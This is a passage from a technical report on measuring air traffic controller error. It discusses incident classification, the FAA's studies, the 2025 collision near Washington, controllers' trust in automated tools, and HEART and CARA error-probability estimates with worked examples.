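It is also harder to do consistently. Analysts measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.40 or less is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent. In a trial of HERA with 26 people, kappa for the cognitive domain was between 0.44 and 0.50. Incident investigators had the highest agreement, at 0.61, while air traffic staff scored 0.23. Agreement fell as the categories became finer, so "expectation bias" is one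 of the least dependable entries in the table. HFACS scored between 0.60 and 0.95 in its own trials, but its coders had a much easier task because they started from a list of causes investigators had already drawn up.

### What the FAA's studies found

The FAA used the term "operational error" for a loss of separation attributable to air traffic control, and for some uses of closed runways. *Examining ATC Operational Errors Using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Scarborough, Bailey and Pounds, 2005) analyzed 5,011 reports from 1998 to 2002. Investigators had ticked 10,754 causes on the official form, and the study dropped those marked "other", leaving 9,404. Two experienced controllers assigned each of the form's 48 boxes to an HFACS category, and the researchers then counted the ticks in each category.

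Of the errors, 86% were skill-based and 14% were decision errors. By subject, 59% of the causes concerned the radar display, 16% communication and 10% coordination. More than half of all causes were failures by controllers to detect something on the display (1,447 times), to understand it (1,205) or to project what would happen next (2,396).

Scarborough and colleagues suggest that decision-support tools may therefore address the smaller part of the problem. That conclusion depends heavily on how they classify errors. The largest single cause, at a quarter of the total, was failing to project the traffic forward. They count this as a skill-based error, but decision-support tools that predict conflicts do this projection.

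The two controllers agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.96) on what the form's 48 boxes meant, but nobody rechecked what had happened in the 5,011 incidents. The study found no causes in supervision, organisation or the controller's condition because the form had nowhere to record them.

The causes investigators find depend on the questions they ask. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial of JANUS on 79 operational errors at facilities that volunteered. The official form yielded 1.7 causes per incident. Interviews with JANUS yielded 3.6 factors in the controller's mental processes and 9.6 in the surrounding conditions, such as traffic, weather and teamwork. Planning and decision-making accounted for 49% and perception and vigilance for 41%, with some overlap. The samples and categories differ too much for a direct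 comparison with the 14% above, but a figure that can vary this much is a poor basis for deciding what kind of assistant to buy.

Two studies that Schroeder and colleagues review suggest that supervision is important. In one, falling numbers of supervisors explained 14% of the variation in operational errors at en-route centres. In the other, the ratio of supervisors to controllers and two measures from staff surveys together explained half the variation in error rates. That close fit may be partly due to chance, because the United States has only about 20 such centres.

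The review also covers 5,559 en-route controllers who worked throughout a seven-year period. Of these, 69% had no operational error, 21% had one and 9% had between two and six. If errors had occurred at random among equally exposed controllers, and the same 69% had none, about 25% would have had one and 5% two or more. Errors were therefore somewhat concentrated among certain controllers, but the figures don't show whether those controllers were less skilled or worked more difficult sectors.

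### The missing denominator

To turn any of these counts into a rate, an analyst has to know how often the error could have happened. Schroeder and colleagues report that 35% of operational errors in one four-year sample came within 20 minutes of a controller taking over a position. Whether this means errors are more likely after a handover depends on the average length of a stint, which the reports didn't include. If every stint lasted an hour, a third of all working time would fall in the first 20 minutes, and 35% would not be unusual. If every stint lasted 100 minutes, only a fifth would, and the early error rate would be 1.75 times the average.

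Radio communication is one of the few areas where researchers have counted errors in both routine work and incidents. They listened to about 50 hours of tape from each type of facility and found errors in fewer than 1% of readbacks. Controllers caught most of those errors. Yet communication errors featured in 36% of en-route operational errors. Both figures can be right because controllers and pilots exchange an enormous number of messages. Researchers could also use the tapes to compare error rates by message length, which they could not do with incident reports. En-route transmissions with five or more pieces of information were 4% of the total but produced 26% of the communication errors, making them about eight times as error-prone as shorter ones.

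The same gap underlies the familiar statement that most incidents involve human error. In the hypothetical sector with 20,000 conflicts a year, controllers fail to resolve 20 and create 5 losses of separation themselves. If equipment faults that no controller could have prevented cause 2 more losses (all figures are illustrative), controller error is involved in 25 of 27 losses, or 93%. Without controllers to resolve the conflicts, there would be 20,002 losses, none involving controller error. If engineers instead fixed the two equipment faults, the sector would be safer, but the share of losses involving controller error would rise to 100%.

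So the share of incidents that involve people is very weak evidence about whether people make the system safer. But this arithmetic doesn't prove that they do, because the 20,000 is an assumption that can't be derived from an incident database.

Records can also differ in which errors they capture. En-route computers in the United States had detected losses of separation automatically since the mid-1980s, but in 2006 approach units and towers still relied on people to report them. A tower might therefore have recorded few errors because its controllers made few or because they did not report them.

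### The collision near Washington

Investigators examine rare accidents far more thoroughly than routine incidents, and the collision of January 29, 2025 shows how much a short incident code can leave out. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* places the collision about half a mile southeast of Reagan National Airport. According to the NTSB's preliminary report of March 2025, the tower controller told the Army helicopter's crew about the jet, which was circling to land on another runway, about two minutes before the collision. The crew reported the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding the other aircraft. The controller approved the request.

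From then on, the controller had reason to believe that the helicopter crew could see the jet and would avoid it. It was dark, however, and a controller cannot tell from a reply of "traffic in sight" which lights a crew is looking at. About 20 seconds before impact, with the conflict alert sounding in the tower, the controller asked the crew whether they had the jet in sight and then told them to pass behind it. The crew missed part of that instruction because they had pressed their own transmit button at the same moment. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists the blocked transmission as a contributing factor, along with the helicopter's height above the published limit for its route and the limitations of the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems.

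The alert prompted the controller to ask one crew a question and give it an instruction, but not to issue the safety alert that investigators thought necessary. The controller was also handling both helicopters and the airport's arrivals and departures, jobs that the tower could split between two people. FLYING lists controller workload among the causes discussed at the NTSB's final meeting.

The NTSB's probable cause finding on the D.C. collision, as quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, and its failure to review such routes or act on earlier recommendations. It then lists "overreliance on visual separation in order to promote efficient traffic flow". The Army's investigation also found systemic breakdowns, according to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures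 behind DC midair collision* (2026).

The FAA already held data containing warning signs. In March 2025 the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. When pilots have accepted visual separation, the usual minimum distances do not apply, so a close pass may not count as a loss of separation.

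An investigator could have ticked "conflict alert" under inappropriate use of displayed data on the form that Scarborough and colleagues studied, and their scheme would have classified this as a decision error. The form had no box for a helicopter route under an approach path. Although the controller missed a chance to prevent this accident, "controller error" is a poor summary of it, because a different controller would have had the same route, the same combined job and the same alert that went off too often.

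### Recording what went right

If failures are a small and unusual sample of controllers' work, one response is to study the rest of it. The Safety-II school, associated with the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, holds that people mostly keep systems safe by adjusting to conditions that procedures do not cover, and that organisations should learn from normal operations as well as failures. In 2019, a NASA team led by Jon Holbrook similarly argued that decisions to reduce people's role in aviation rest on unrepresentative data. The team explored how reports, interviews and flight recordings could capture what people do well. Schroeder and colleagues had already recommended that the FAA collect baseline data on normal operations, because without it nobody could tell which conditions were specific to errors.

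Successes in everyday work are hard to count, because the worst of several ways to handle the same traffic can score highest in a tally of saves. In the earlier example, BAW123 and AEU666 were due to cross at 34,000 feet. If the planner refuses AEU666 that level, no conflict arises and there is nothing to count. If the controller holds BAW123 at 33,000 feet with several minutes to spare, that is a routine clearance. If the controller forgets both aircraft until the alert sounds, then turns one with 20 seconds to spare, everyone in the room will call it a save.

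The total also depends on what the analyst counts as a save. If every resolved conflict counts, the hypothetical sector has 19,980 saves a year against 20 failures, or about 1,000 to 1. If only conflicts resolved in the last two minutes count, and there are 400 of them (an illustrative figure), the ratio is 20 to 1. Neither ratio shows what would have happened if the controller had not acted, since a colleague or a pilot might have stepped in. Both counts can also include conflicts that the controller created and then resolved.

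### Measuring encounters instead of breaches

Defining the count by where the aircraft are and where they are heading can make it less arbitrary. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), a paper from the trade association of air traffic providers, argues for what it calls time-to-conflict measures. Software takes the recorded positions of two aircraft, projects both forward as if no pilot or controller will intervene, and finds their closest point of approach. It repeats this every few seconds. The FAA, EUROCONTROL, the UK provider NATS and the Dutch provider LVNL have each built a version.

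LVNL's score runs from 0 to 15, with higher scores meaning more risk. It adds three parts, each worth up to 5 points:

time: max(0, 5 − ⌊seconds to closest approach ÷ 10⌋)

sideways: max(0, 5 − ⌊miles apart at closest approach ÷ 0.5⌋)

vertical: max(0, 5 − ⌊feet apart at closest approach ÷ 150⌋)

The half-brackets mean "round down". Suppose that BAW123, cleared to 33,000 feet, is passing 32,800 and climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, and that the closest approach is 36 seconds away. If it kept climbing, it would reach 34,000 feet at that moment, about 1.4 miles from AEU666. The score is 2 for time, 3 for sideways distance and 5 for vertical distance, for a total of 10 out of 15. A few seconds later BAW123 levels off, the vertical score drops to 0, and the aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart without anyone having broken a rule.

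This high score is useful for identifying an encounter in which safety depended on a crew levelling off where the controller had told them to. Counting it against the controller would be badly misleading, because the controller chose the clearance that instructors recommend. CANSO calls the scores preliminary and acknowledges that they do not account for what pilots and controllers intend. It also worries that managers might use them to blame people for legal manoeuvres.

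The scores are more useful for ranking than as absolute measures of risk. A large provider may get thousands of flagged encounters a day, enough to show whether a new procedure or assistant changes the pattern long before a loss of separation would. At Washington, a tool of this kind could have drawn attention to the helicopter route on any ordinary day. But it cannot show who or what kept the aircraft apart. The projection is calculated as if nobody intervenes, but without controllers some of the aircraft would have been on different paths, and a safe outcome may be due to the route design, the crew or luck. Assessors therefore get a much better denominator from these tools than from incident reports, but they still have to find out what each person contributed.

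### How controllers learn where to trust a tool

Position data also don't show how a controller decided whether to believe a tool, so researchers have to observe controllers and ask them. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, report on an ethnography, a study of people at work in their normal setting. The researchers observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also recorded discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership developing AI agents for air traffic control.

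One controller described a tool that showed potential conflicts for an aircraft the controller wanted to climb. The controller estimated that "at least half" of these were never conflicts and said the skill lay in weeding those out. Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but that they would be careful in the odd cases where they had been caught out before. Both remarks could be true of a single tool. Suppose, for illustration, that it examines 100 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are real conflicts, and flags 16 pairs, 8 of them correctly. It classifies 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, but half of its warnings are spurious.

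Controllers learn when they can rely on a tool and when they should look again, which Procter and Rouncefield call learning the tool's "trust contours". They learn some of this by relying on the tool when they shouldn't have, and much of it from colleagues on the same watch (the group that shares a shift pattern), who swap tips and notice each other's shortcuts. Watches use the same equipment differently, so two groups with identical software may not be equally reliable with it.

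In their 2026 paper, Procter and Rouncefield add that controllers adjust their trust in people too. A controller working with a familiar, experienced colleague may leave more unsaid and use shortcuts that get aircraft through faster, but is more cautious and explicit with someone newly qualified. An automated assistant that takes over one of these jobs would have to fit into arrangements that no procedure describes. A controller who mainly supervises it may also get less of the practice that this judgement depends on.

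The study covered twelve controllers and two rooms, which is enough to show that these practices exist and to suggest questions for a larger study, but not to show how common they are. The false-alert rate of "at least half" is one person's recollection of a tool that the paper does not name, not a measurement, and people remember annoying alerts well. The study is better evidence against the assumption that controllers either trust a tool or don't. An assessor who models controllers with a single level of trust will probably get the result wrong in the cases where the tool is weakest.

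Procter and Rouncefield go further and conclude that a tool need not be perfectly dependable to be useful, provided that controllers can recognise where it fails. This is plausible, but their study did not check whether controllers recognise those places correctly, and experience does not always show them. A controller who ignores a spurious warning can learn from seeing the aircraft pass safely, but one who acts on it never finds out that it was spurious. Controllers can learn from a conflict that the tool misses only if somebody notices it, and a software update can change where the tool fails while controllers keep their old habits. To test whether controllers judge a tool's limits accurately, researchers have to give them a tool whose errors are known in advance.

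## Estimating how often a controller will make an error

In the fault tree for go-arounds, the 4% chance that the controller sees the danger too late and the 1% chance of a faulty instruction were both invented. Analysts can rarely calculate real values from incident records, because nobody counts the occasions when an error could have happened but didn't. Human reliability assessment is a family of methods for estimating these probabilities. An analyst defines a task, looks up an error rate for tasks of that kind, and adjusts it for the conditions in which the person works.

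The nuclear industry has estimated human error probabilities since at least the early 1980s, but air traffic control started later. Kirwan and Gibson (2007) wrote in *CARA* that air traffic management had almost no data on error probabilities, particularly because its staff are so good at recovering from errors. When a pilot or colleague corrects a slip within seconds, there is usually no incident report to count.

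### From a generic task to a probability

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, is a quick general-purpose method that Jerry Williams introduced in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, describe how an analyst uses it:

1. Choose which of nine generic task types is most like the task in question. Each type has a nominal error probability.
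2. Pick out the error-producing conditions that apply, from a list of 38. Each has a maximum effect, the largest factor by which it can multiply the error probability.
3. Judge how strongly each condition applies in this case. This is the assessed proportion of effect, and 1 means the full effect.
4. Combine the numbers.

The formula is:

HEP = P × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

HEP is the human error probability, P is the error probability for the generic task, E is the maximum effect of each condition, and A is the assessed proportion of that effect. The bracket equals E when A is 1 and is close to 1 when A is close to 0, in which case the condition has almost no effect on HEP.

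In Bell and Holroyd's example, someone has to return a system to its normal state by following a procedure, a task with a nominal error probability of 0.003. Inexperience (maximum 3, proportion 0.4) contributes a factor of 1.8, having to use a technique opposite to the familiar one (maximum 6, proportion 1) contributes 6, and misjudging the risk (maximum 4, proportion 0.8) contributes 3.4. Multiplying the nominal probability by all three factors gives 0.11, or about one error in nine attempts. Bell and Holroyd give bounds of 0.07 to 0.58, but multiplying the task's own upper bound of 0.009 by the same factors gives only 0.33.

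### CARA's numbers for controllers

Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA) uses HEART's formula with tasks and conditions chosen for air traffic control. Gibson and Kirwan give the fullest public account in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases* (2008). They took error rates from an existing database, published experiments and simulations, and used expert judgement where they had to. Kirwan, Gibson and Hickling had taken a first step in *Human error data collection as a precursor to the development* (2008) by deriving some error probabilities in air traffic management itself.

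Where several studies covered the same task, Gibson and Kirwan combined them with a geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by powers of ten. If one study finds an error rate of 0.001 and another finds 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.01, while the ordinary average is about 0.05, which the lower figure barely affects. The bounds are 95% confidence intervals for the geometric mean.

| Controller's task | Error probability | Bounds |
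|---|---|---|
| Search the radar display or flight strips, with some confusable information | 0.005 | 0.002–0.02 |
| Respond to a visual change on the display | 0.13 | 0.05–0.3 |
| Respond to a unique and trusted audible and visual indication | 0.0004 | None given |
| Identify a routine conflict | 0.01 | Holding value |
| Identify an unanticipated change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Solve a conflict of some complexity | 0.01 | Holding value |
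| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09–0.39 |
| Plan aircraft into or out of the sector | 0.01 | Holding value |
| Carry out a routine part of managing the sector | 0.003 | Holding value |
| Say the wrong thing in an instruction (verbal slip) | 0.002 | 0.001–0.003 |
| Press or select the wrong one of two simple options (physical slip) | 0.002 | 0.0008–0.004 |

The four holding values are placeholders that need better supporting data. They cover most of a controller's ordinary work: finding conflicts, solving them, planning traffic and handling routine flights. The values for slips, noticing changes and solving conflicts in a hurry have better support. The evidence is therefore weakest for the tasks that matter most to a claim about the controller's contribution.

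Readers can also be too reassured by the bounds. A confidence interval for a mean shows how precisely the studies estimate the average error rate, not how much the rate varies between sectors or controllers. More studies would narrow the interval even if the sectors differed just as much.

CARA has 22 error-producing conditions. These are the ones most relevant to an assistant:

| Condition | Maximum effect |
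|---|---|
| Having to unlearn a technique and apply an opposing one | 24 |
| Unfamiliarity, or inadequate training or experience | 20 |
| Time pressure | 11 |
| Traffic complexity | 10 |
| Shift from anticipating events to reacting to them | 10 |
| Cognitive overload | 6 |
| Poor or ambiguous feedback from the system | 5 |
| Low vigilance | 3 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 |
| Unreliable instrumentation | 1.6 |
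| Trust in system | No value |
| Unavailable equipment or degraded mode | No value |

Gibson and Kirwan drew these effects from other methods, mostly developed for nuclear plants or for industry in general, and planned to check them later against incident data. They warn that some of the effects have little support.

### A missed conflict, worked through

BAW123 is climbing towards AEU666's level again, and the question is how likely the controller is to miss it. Suppose a rush of traffic arrives near the end of a tiring shift. The generic task is identifying a routine conflict, at 0.01. The analyst judges that time pressure applies at a proportion of 0.2 and low vigilance at 0.5:

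time pressure: (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3

low vigilance: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2

HEP = 0.01 × 3 × 2 = 0.06

The analyst sets both proportions by judgement, and the method gives no rule for choosing 0.2 rather than 0.4 for this particular rush. The estimate changes a lot when the proportions change.

| Analyst's view of the conditions | Time pressure | Low vigilance | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
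| As weak as the method allows | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Half the original proportions | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Original | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Double the original proportions | 0.4 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Full effect | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

A probability of 0.06 doesn't mean that 6% of conflicts end in a loss of separation. If it applied to all 20,000 conflicts in the hypothetical sector, controllers would miss 1,200 a year, while only 20 go unresolved. The rest would have to be caught on a second look or by a colleague, a pilot or an alert. CARA's one-line task description leaves open whether "identify" means at first glance or in time to resolve the conflict, so the analyst has to decide. An analyst who takes 0.01 as the chance of never finding the conflict and then also credits the controller's second look counts the same recovery twice.

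The spread in the table is wide enough that two analysts who disagree only about how rushed and tired the controller is could reach opposite conclusions about whether the sector is safe enough. Suppose that the controller initially missed all 20 unresolved conflicts, that those 20 correspond to the figure of 0.06, and that other people and systems catch the same share of missed conflicts regardless of how many there are. Halving both proportions then gives 10 unresolved conflicts a year, and doubling them gives 50. With the 5 losses that controllers introduce themselves, the total is 15 to 55, or 1.5 to 5.5 accidents per billion flight hours, compared with a target of 5.

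Analysts might also disagree about which conditions to include. Traffic complexity, cognitive overload and time pressure are listed separately, but in a busy sector all three may describe the same situation. Adding complexity at 0.2 multiplies the result by 2.8, and adding overload at 0.2 then doubles it, which raises an estimate of 0.06 to 0.34 with no change in the traffic. Bell and Holroyd list double counting among HEART's drawbacks. Gibson and Kirwan address one case by telling analysts not to add time pressure when the task is already defined as solving a complex conflict under time pressure.

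With enough conditions, the product can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. HEART's rule is to treat anything above 1 as 1. Matsuoka and Amai (2019), in *Evaluating human error data for hazards in air-traffic control*, use a formula from SPAR-H, a nuclear method, that avoids the problem. If F is the product of all the factors:

HEP = (P × F) ÷ (P × (F − 1) + 1)

For the routine conflict, this formula gives 0.057, hardly different from 0.06. For noticing an unanticipated change, where P is 0.3, the same two conditions give 1.8 by plain multiplication and 0.72 by the formula. How conditions combine is still unsettled. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid PNNL, a national laboratory, to examine the technical basis for how one of the commission's newer methods combines them.

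### Whether an assistant's alert earns 0.0004

The largest contrast in CARA's task list is between two ways of getting a controller's attention. Controllers fail to respond to a visual change on the display, such as an aircraft label going from bright to dim, 13% of the time. They fail to respond 0.04% of the time when the signal is unique and trusted and they can both see and hear it.

The design lesson is to give anything urgent its own sound as well as its own appearance. In one of Gibson and Kirwan's trials, a safety case for a display showing controllers the position and identity of airport traffic, CARA highlighted the value of a dedicated audible and visual alarm, which the earlier analysis had not brought out.

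For the SafeOPS go-around label, 0.13 is a fairer figure than the 0.0004 that an assistant's developer might be tempted to claim, because the label is only visual. The conflict alert in the Washington tower was audible, but it went off so often that it would be hard to call it trusted.

The table's value of 0.0004 is for a trusted alert, and a designer can't build in that trust because it depends on how often the alert has been right in that particular operations room. Larwood and colleagues warn that controllers may come to ignore an alert that keeps being unhelpful. If they wrongly dismiss 1 genuine alert in 50 (an illustrative rate), the failure probability is at least 0.02, or 50 times the table's value. An assessor should therefore ask for the alert's false-alarm rate and for evidence of what controllers did when it sounded, and shouldn't use 0.0004 for a new tool that has neither. Gibson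 and Kirwan also give no bounds for that value.

After responding to the signal, the controller still has to solve the conflict. If the two steps are independent, the OR rule for fault trees gives the chance of failing at either step.

| Type of warning | Time to solve it normally (0.01) | Complex and rushed (0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual change only (0.13) | 14% | 30% |
| Unique, trusted, seen and heard (0.0004) | 1% | 19% |

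The better signal cuts failures to less than a tenth of their original number when the warning comes early, but removes only about a third of them when the controller is already short of time, because most of the remaining failures then come from not finding a solution. A perfect alarm 20 seconds before a collision may be less useful than a mediocre one five minutes before. The 0.01 in the table is a placeholder, but the pattern would hold even if the true value were several times higher.

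### No value for trust

CARA includes "trust in system" and "unavailable equipment/degraded mode" as conditions but has no maximum effect for either. These are two of the conditions an assessor of an AI assistant most needs, because the first covers controllers who rely on the tool too much or too little, and the second covers what happens when it stops working. Matsuoka and Amai call the first condition "over or under-trust in system or automation" in their version of the list. They also collected dozens of multipliers from other methods, for conditions such as missing labels and low motivation, but none is for trust.

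Leaving out a condition because it has no value amounts to giving it a value of 1, which here means assuming that trust makes no difference. The closest condition with a value is unreliable instrumentation, but its value of 1.6 gives it the smallest effect of any condition in CARA. At full strength, it would raise the chance of missing a routine conflict only from 0.01 to 0.016. An assistant that is usually right, but occasionally wrong in a way that is hard to see, probably has more influence than that.

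The assessor can work around this gap by calculating how large the missing effect would have to be to matter. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that an assistant takes over some routine work, so that time pressure in the earlier example falls from a proportion of 0.2 to 0.05. Its factor drops from 3 to 1.5, and the chance of missing the conflict halves from 0.06 to 0.03. A trust effect with a factor of 2 would cancel that gain. If trust had the same maximum effect as time pressure, it would reach that factor at a proportion of only 0.1. The true effect is still unknown, but the calculation shows what size of effect an experiment must be able to detect.

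A single multiplier may be the wrong way to represent trust. By definition, error-producing conditions in CARA only make performance worse, but trusting an assistant makes a controller more reliable when the assistant is right and less reliable when it is wrong. The average effect therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong and in which cases. Under-trust has the opposite effects. Some other methods allow for helpful conditions, and Matsuoka and Amai list a factor of 0.1 for support from a different method or procedure, but applying that factor to an assistant would assume that it helps in every case.

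The task list also has no entry for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, or for supervising software that acts by itself. An analyst could treat checking a recommendation as a search of the display and use its value of 0.005, but searching for conflicts unprompted is a different task from looking at a proposed solution that the controller is inclined to agree with.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) reports that research on human error probabilities is usually done separately from research on AI failure. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, July 2026) applies a newer method to the crew of the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, after faulty sensor data led software to push the nose down repeatedly. It estimates error probabilities for each of the crew's tasks, but leaves AI failures, and the assessment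 of person and AI together, to future work.

### Three trials, and tests against real error rates

Gibson and Kirwan tried CARA in three existing safety cases, making 27 assessments. One case concerned a landing guidance system, one the airport display, and one a procedure for low visibility using future equipment. All three already contained some estimates of human error, which CARA's results could replace or appear alongside. For the airport display, the original experts had made estimates for whole tasks, so the team had to break these down with small fault trees before any of CARA's generic tasks would fit.

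In the landing guidance case, CARA could be compared directly with HEART. The HEART analysts had used only two generic task types, while the CARA analysts used six and needed fewer conditions to adjust them. The two methods' results were generally within a factor of ten of each other. Gibson and Kirwan call this a positive indication of convergence, but add that it does not show that either method is reliable.

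The comparison is weak evidence even that the two methods converge. CARA borrows HEART's formula and some of its multipliers, so they should agree to some extent. A factor of ten in either direction would also put the estimate of 0.06 anywhere between 0.006, a minor concern, and 0.6, a likely failure. Only 4 of the 13 tasks compared were controllers' tasks, and the rest belonged to pilots and to people maintaining or setting up equipment.

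A proper test compares estimates with measured error rates. Bell and Holroyd describe the best-known test, which Kirwan and others published in 1997. Thirty practitioners each estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks whose true values the organisers knew. Ten used HEART, ten used THERP (the nuclear industry's detailed handbook method) and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method that Kirwan had developed. Estimates correlated significantly with the true values for all three methods, and accuracy was reasonable. No method did better than the others. The practitioners were less consistent with one another than they should have been.

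A correlation between estimated and true error rates is good evidence that a method can rank tasks correctly. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, since they could all be ten times too high and still correlate perfectly with the true rates.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took part in a more demanding international study. Teams using different methods predicted how nuclear plant crews would perform defined actions in a simulator in Norway, including nine actions during a steam generator tube rupture. Independent experts then compared the predictions with what the crews did. Forester, Liao and colleagues followed this with a study at a US plant's simulator, this time with several teams using each method. This let them separate differences between methods from differences between analysts.

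*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) concludes from such studies that quick HEART assessments broadly correlate with known data. None of these studies tested CARA, and Kirwan and Gibson themselves stress that air traffic control is very different from running a nuclear plant.

Bell and Williams also rechecked HEART's multipliers. They searched about 25,000 papers and abstracts for experiments with usable error counts, at least ten people in each condition, and participants who resembled a working population. They found 180 papers that qualified. They kept the multipliers for 32 of the 38 original conditions, including about 11 for time pressure, and raised the other six. They also added distraction, with a maximum effect of 4, and time of day, at 2.4.

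This review is more careful than most such numbers get, but the conditions it "kept" include both those for which new evidence agreed with the old value and those for which there was no new evidence. Some of the revisions rest on very little evidence. The multiplier for having more people present than the task needs went from 1.03 to 1.2 largely because of one study, in which learner drivers failed their test more often when another candidate was in the car. Williams, who invented HEART, was one of the two reviewers, and his company paid part of the cost.

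### CARA since 2008

Gibson and Kirwan wrote in 2008 that EUROCONTROL was still reviewing CARA and had not yet released it for use in assessments. A year later, Bell and Holroyd listed it as not publicly available. The online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary has an entry, *Controller Action Reliability Assessment* (2022), that describes CARA in one sentence and refers readers to the 2008 paper. The public version is therefore still the 2008 trial version, in which some values are blank and others, including the 0.01 for a missed conflict, are placeholders.

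One team nevertheless applied CARA in an airport control tower, after interviewing and observing the controllers, and found the highest error probability in managing emergencies. This result is plausible, but CARA's task list more or less guarantees it, because the list gives complex conflicts under time pressure a starting error probability of 0.19 before anyone has observed a controller.

Matsuoka and Amai may have made better use of CARA by treating its 22 conditions as a checklist of reasons a controller might fail, which is useful even without the multipliers. They studied a Japanese proposal to mix straight and curved approaches to the same runway, which would mean controllers could no longer simply line aircraft up behind each other. In one entry, a controller watching the gap between two aircraft on the straight approach overlooks a third arriving on the curve, with traffic complexity,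 fatigue and stress as background conditions.

They took their probabilities from other sources, partly because the European database behind much of this work is closed to the public. These sources can give very different values for the same type of error. For misinterpretation, one gives 0.02 and another, based on people misunderstanding a written procedure in a simulator, gives 0.00078, about 26 times lower. The two figures probably describe different tasks, but an analyst in a hurry could miss this because both have the same label.

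### Is a weak number better than none?

Gibson and Kirwan answer critics of estimating how often controllers make errors by pointing out that safety cases already contain numbers. Engineers state how often a radar or a radio will fail, and if human factors specialists can only answer in words, the assessment will either leave the controller out or include somebody's guess. A shared scale also helps a provider decide whether to spend money on better equipment or on making the controller's task easier. They accept that some of their colleagues think human performance doesn't belong in a fault tree at all, but see a "pragmatic requirement" to join the discussion in its existing form.

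They are right that the likely alternative to CARA is a less explicit guess. In the airport display case, CARA replaced expert estimates, raising some and lowering others, and its assumptions were at least written down where others could challenge them. The argument is weaker where CARA has no data of its own. A holding value of 0.01 is also a guess, but it looks much more like a measurement than most guesses do.

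A more serious objection is that CARA isn't aimed at errors of commission, in which a person deliberately does something that turns out to be wrong. Gibson and Kirwan acknowledge this, and reviewers have long criticised first-generation methods such as HEART for neglecting the same errors. The controller in Washington who approved visual separation made an error of this kind rather than a slip or an oversight, and so does a controller who accepts a bad recommendation from an assistant. Later methods try to cover such errors, but Bell and Holroyd found in 2009 that nobody had validated them empirically and that few people in Britain used them.

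Isaac, Straeter and Van Damme (2004), in *A Method for Predicting Human Error in ATM (HERA-PREDICT)*, argue that the work situation affects performance far more than individual differences do, and that control is a team activity. In CARA, however, the analyst estimates one person's error at a time and can represent colleagues only through conditions such as poor coordination or a lack of independent checking. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* goes further, urging the profession to move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems.

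As with other risk estimates, these weaknesses matter less when two estimates are compared with each other than when one is compared with a target level of safety, because the generic probability of an unchanged task cancels out. The finding that an assistant halves errors by easing time pressure would still hold if the generic probability should have been 0.03 instead of 0.01, although it would still depend on the judged proportions and on the effect of trust, which the estimate neglects. An assessor who has to compare an estimate with a target should at least have two analysts work separately and report the range between their results.

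*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) sets out 165 detailed requirements in eight areas, from design to the readiness of the organisation. Design teams have applied them to three prototypes, two for the cockpit and one for a control tower. These requirements can improve an AI assistant before its design is fixed, but they don't provide the probabilities an analyst needs for a fault tree. An analyst who needs the probability that controllers will rely too much on an assistant still has to measure it by watching them work with one that is sometimes wrong.

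## Combining the controller's reliability with the machine's

Multiplying a controller's error probability by an assistant's miss rate gives the chance that both miss a conflict only if their misses are independent. If each misses 1 conflict in 100, multiplication gives 1 in 10,000, which can be far too low. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft of the manual behind THERP, gives an example with two adjacent valves. The system works if either valve is open, and an operator forgets to open a valve of this type 1 time in 100. The chance of forgetting both is 1 in 10,000 if the two errors are independent, but 1 in 100 if an operator who forgets one valve is sure to forget the other.

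A controller and a piece of software rarely have much in common, but they face the same traffic, and some conflicts are hard for both. As a result, they can tend to fail on the same occasions even if neither influences the other. This tendency is called dependence.

### Easy conflicts and hard ones

Suppose that 90% of the conflicts in a sector are easy, such as two level aircraft on crossing tracks, and 10% are hard, such as an aircraft climbing at an unpredictable rate through a busy level. Suppose also that an alerting assistant (the machine) misses 1% of the easy conflicts and 40% of the hard ones, while the controller working without it misses 1% and 30%. A miss means not noticing the conflict in time for a routine solution, so later barriers may still prevent a loss of separation.

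machine: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%

controller: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.19%, or 19 conflicts in 10,000 that both would miss. The correct order is to multiply within each class and then take the average:

both miss: 0.9 × (1% × 1%) + 0.1 × (40% × 30%) = 1.21%

That is 121 conflicts in 10,000, more than six times as many, and all but one of them are hard. The general formula is:

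P(both miss) = average machine miss rate × average controller miss rate + covariance

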